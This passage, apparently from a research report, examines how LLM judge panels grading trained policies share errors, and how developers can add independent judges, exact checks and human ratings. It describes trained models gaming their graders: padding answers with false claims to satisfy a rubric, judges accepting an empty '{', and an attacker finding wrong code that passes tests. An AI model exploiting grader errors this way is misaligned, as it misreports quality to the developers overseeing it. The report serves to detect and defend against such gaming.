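The rubrics help explain the pattern. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact or a warning to see a doctor. Less than 9% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than anticipating every way it could go wrong. During training, answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims.

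All three judges were unseen raters, but they used the same rubric as in training. Any flaw the rubric did not penalise was therefore a shared error with β = 1, however carefully the judges applied it. Mahmoud and colleagues had checked the judges against medical and scientific experts, but only on whether an answer met a given criterion, not on whether meeting the criteria made an answer good.

The judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral either. Their instructions were to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These criteria match the trained model's faults quite closely, and no people made the same overall comparison. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model in only 57% of the clear cases. The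 experiment shows that the rubric hid a real trade-off between completeness and other qualities, but how bad that trade-off is for patients remains uncertain.

### Building a more independent panel

Choosing judges from different companies is sensible mainly because it limits self-preference, but it does less to reduce other errors. In Kohli's main dataset, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family lowered the panel's effective size from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

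Rewording the judges' instructions had almost no effect on the effective size, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues got a very different result because they changed what they asked the judges to assess. A developer who wants varied instructions should therefore ask each judge a different question. One judge might check a list of criteria, another count false claims, and a third choose the answer a user would prefer.

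Testing candidate judges with bad answers also helps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports how often judges from several model families accept empty answers like the lone "{" in Lyu and colleagues' study. The average rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Judges can therefore share a weakness to very different degrees, and a developer can choose the ones that show it least.

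Models fitted to human data, such as reward models trained on people's choices and Phan and colleagues' MIMESIS, can add information that another general-purpose model lacks. But fitting several copies of one model to the same data may give them the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments in which groups of reward models that differed from the start of pretraining were harder to exploit than groups that differed only in their final training, though even members of the more varied groups shared some failures.

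Exact checks are valuable because they tend to fail in different ways from language-model raters. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on mathematics problems in which a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. A rule-based checker accepted none, but it rejected 10.4% of correct ones, often because of how they were written. Exact checks can also be gamed. In one study Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found incorrect code that passed the tests for 28.5% of a set of programming tasks. For a conversation, an exact check may cover only part of what matters, such as whether a booking is correct, and miss how the assistant treated the customer.

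Tasks with checkable answers can also help readers interpret a judge's score. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with pairs of judges. Its best policy for medicine beat the best one trained with a single judge by 0.025 on HealthBench, which was graded by GPT-4o-mini, also a training judge in one of the pairs. In science, where the test questions had known answers, the lead was only 0.006. This difference does not prove that the medical result was inflated, because the subjects and training runs differed. In fact, a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone did worse on a sample of HealthBench than policies trained with either of the other judges used in the pairs.

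A single rater with different errors can add more to a panel than many similar ones. If four judges correlate at 0.6 with one another and a fifth is independent of them, the panel's effective size is 2.0. If the fifth correlates with the rest at 0.6 too, the effective size is 1.5, and adding more such judges will never bring it to 2.0.

Cleverer averaging is a poor substitute for independent raters. The standard methods that Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real panel and an independent one, even with weights set using the correct answers. Liu, Harrington and colleagues had more success by ignoring training answers on which two judges strongly disagreed, which raised the HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347. That method filters out many mistakes made by only one judge, but it keeps any answer that both judges overrate.

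### Using a human sample

People are the most useful outside reference for a policy meant to serve people, and even a small sample of their ratings can be informative. In the opening example, the unseen raters report a gain of 7. Suppose people rate the starting model and the chosen checkpoint on the same 100 tasks, and the difference between the two ratings of a task has a standard deviation of 20 points. If they find an average gain of 2, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 6. That interval is wide, but it excludes 7, so the developer knows that the panel overstates the gain. With 400 tasks and the same average gain, the interval is about 0 to 4, which implies that β is between 0.38 and 0.58.

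If each person did one task for $10, the rate Suh and colleagues paid, the smaller sample would cost about $1,000 and the larger one $4,000. Specialists cost more, but they may be necessary because an ordinary participant may like a confident medical answer for the same reason that a judge overrates it, and miss the same false claim.

Developers often ask people to settle the cases where judges disagree. This works well for correcting individual judges' mistakes, but it misses the mistakes that all the judges share. People should also review some answers that every judge rated highly. If 9.1% of those are bad, as in Kohli's unanimous cases, a random sample of 30 has a 94% chance of including at least one bad answer.

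A developer can use the same labelled answers to estimate how similar the judges' errors are. Kohli's estimates of effective size stabilized with about 200 items, so the developer could run this check before training and replace a redundant judge. The developer would need to repeat the check on the trained policy's answers, because training may have led the policy to exploit judge errors that were rare at the start.

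### What an imperfect panel still catches

A developer could reasonably reply that an imperfect panel is much better than none. In the opening example, the unseen raters overstate the gain by 5 points, compared with 10 for A. An unseen panel ranks a worse checkpoint higher only if βe is larger than the loss in quality, so at β = 0.5 the exploited error must be twice as large to reverse the panel's ranking as to reverse A's.

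There is good evidence that related judges can still catch overfitting. Liu, Yu and colleagues' gold judge caught it in every policy trained with the judges that gave immediate scores. Afrin and Shihab used a panel of five reward models, and single models from the same group, to pick one of 32 answers to each mathematics problem. The panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the single models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the quality of its choices less.

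If scores from the seen raters rise much more than scores from the unseen ones, the developer has good reason to inspect the run, even if the panel is poor. A small gap between the two gains is reassuring only to the extent that the developer has reason to think the raters make different mistakes. Often the cheapest way to check whether they do is to have people read some of the highest-scoring answers before paying for a sixth rater.
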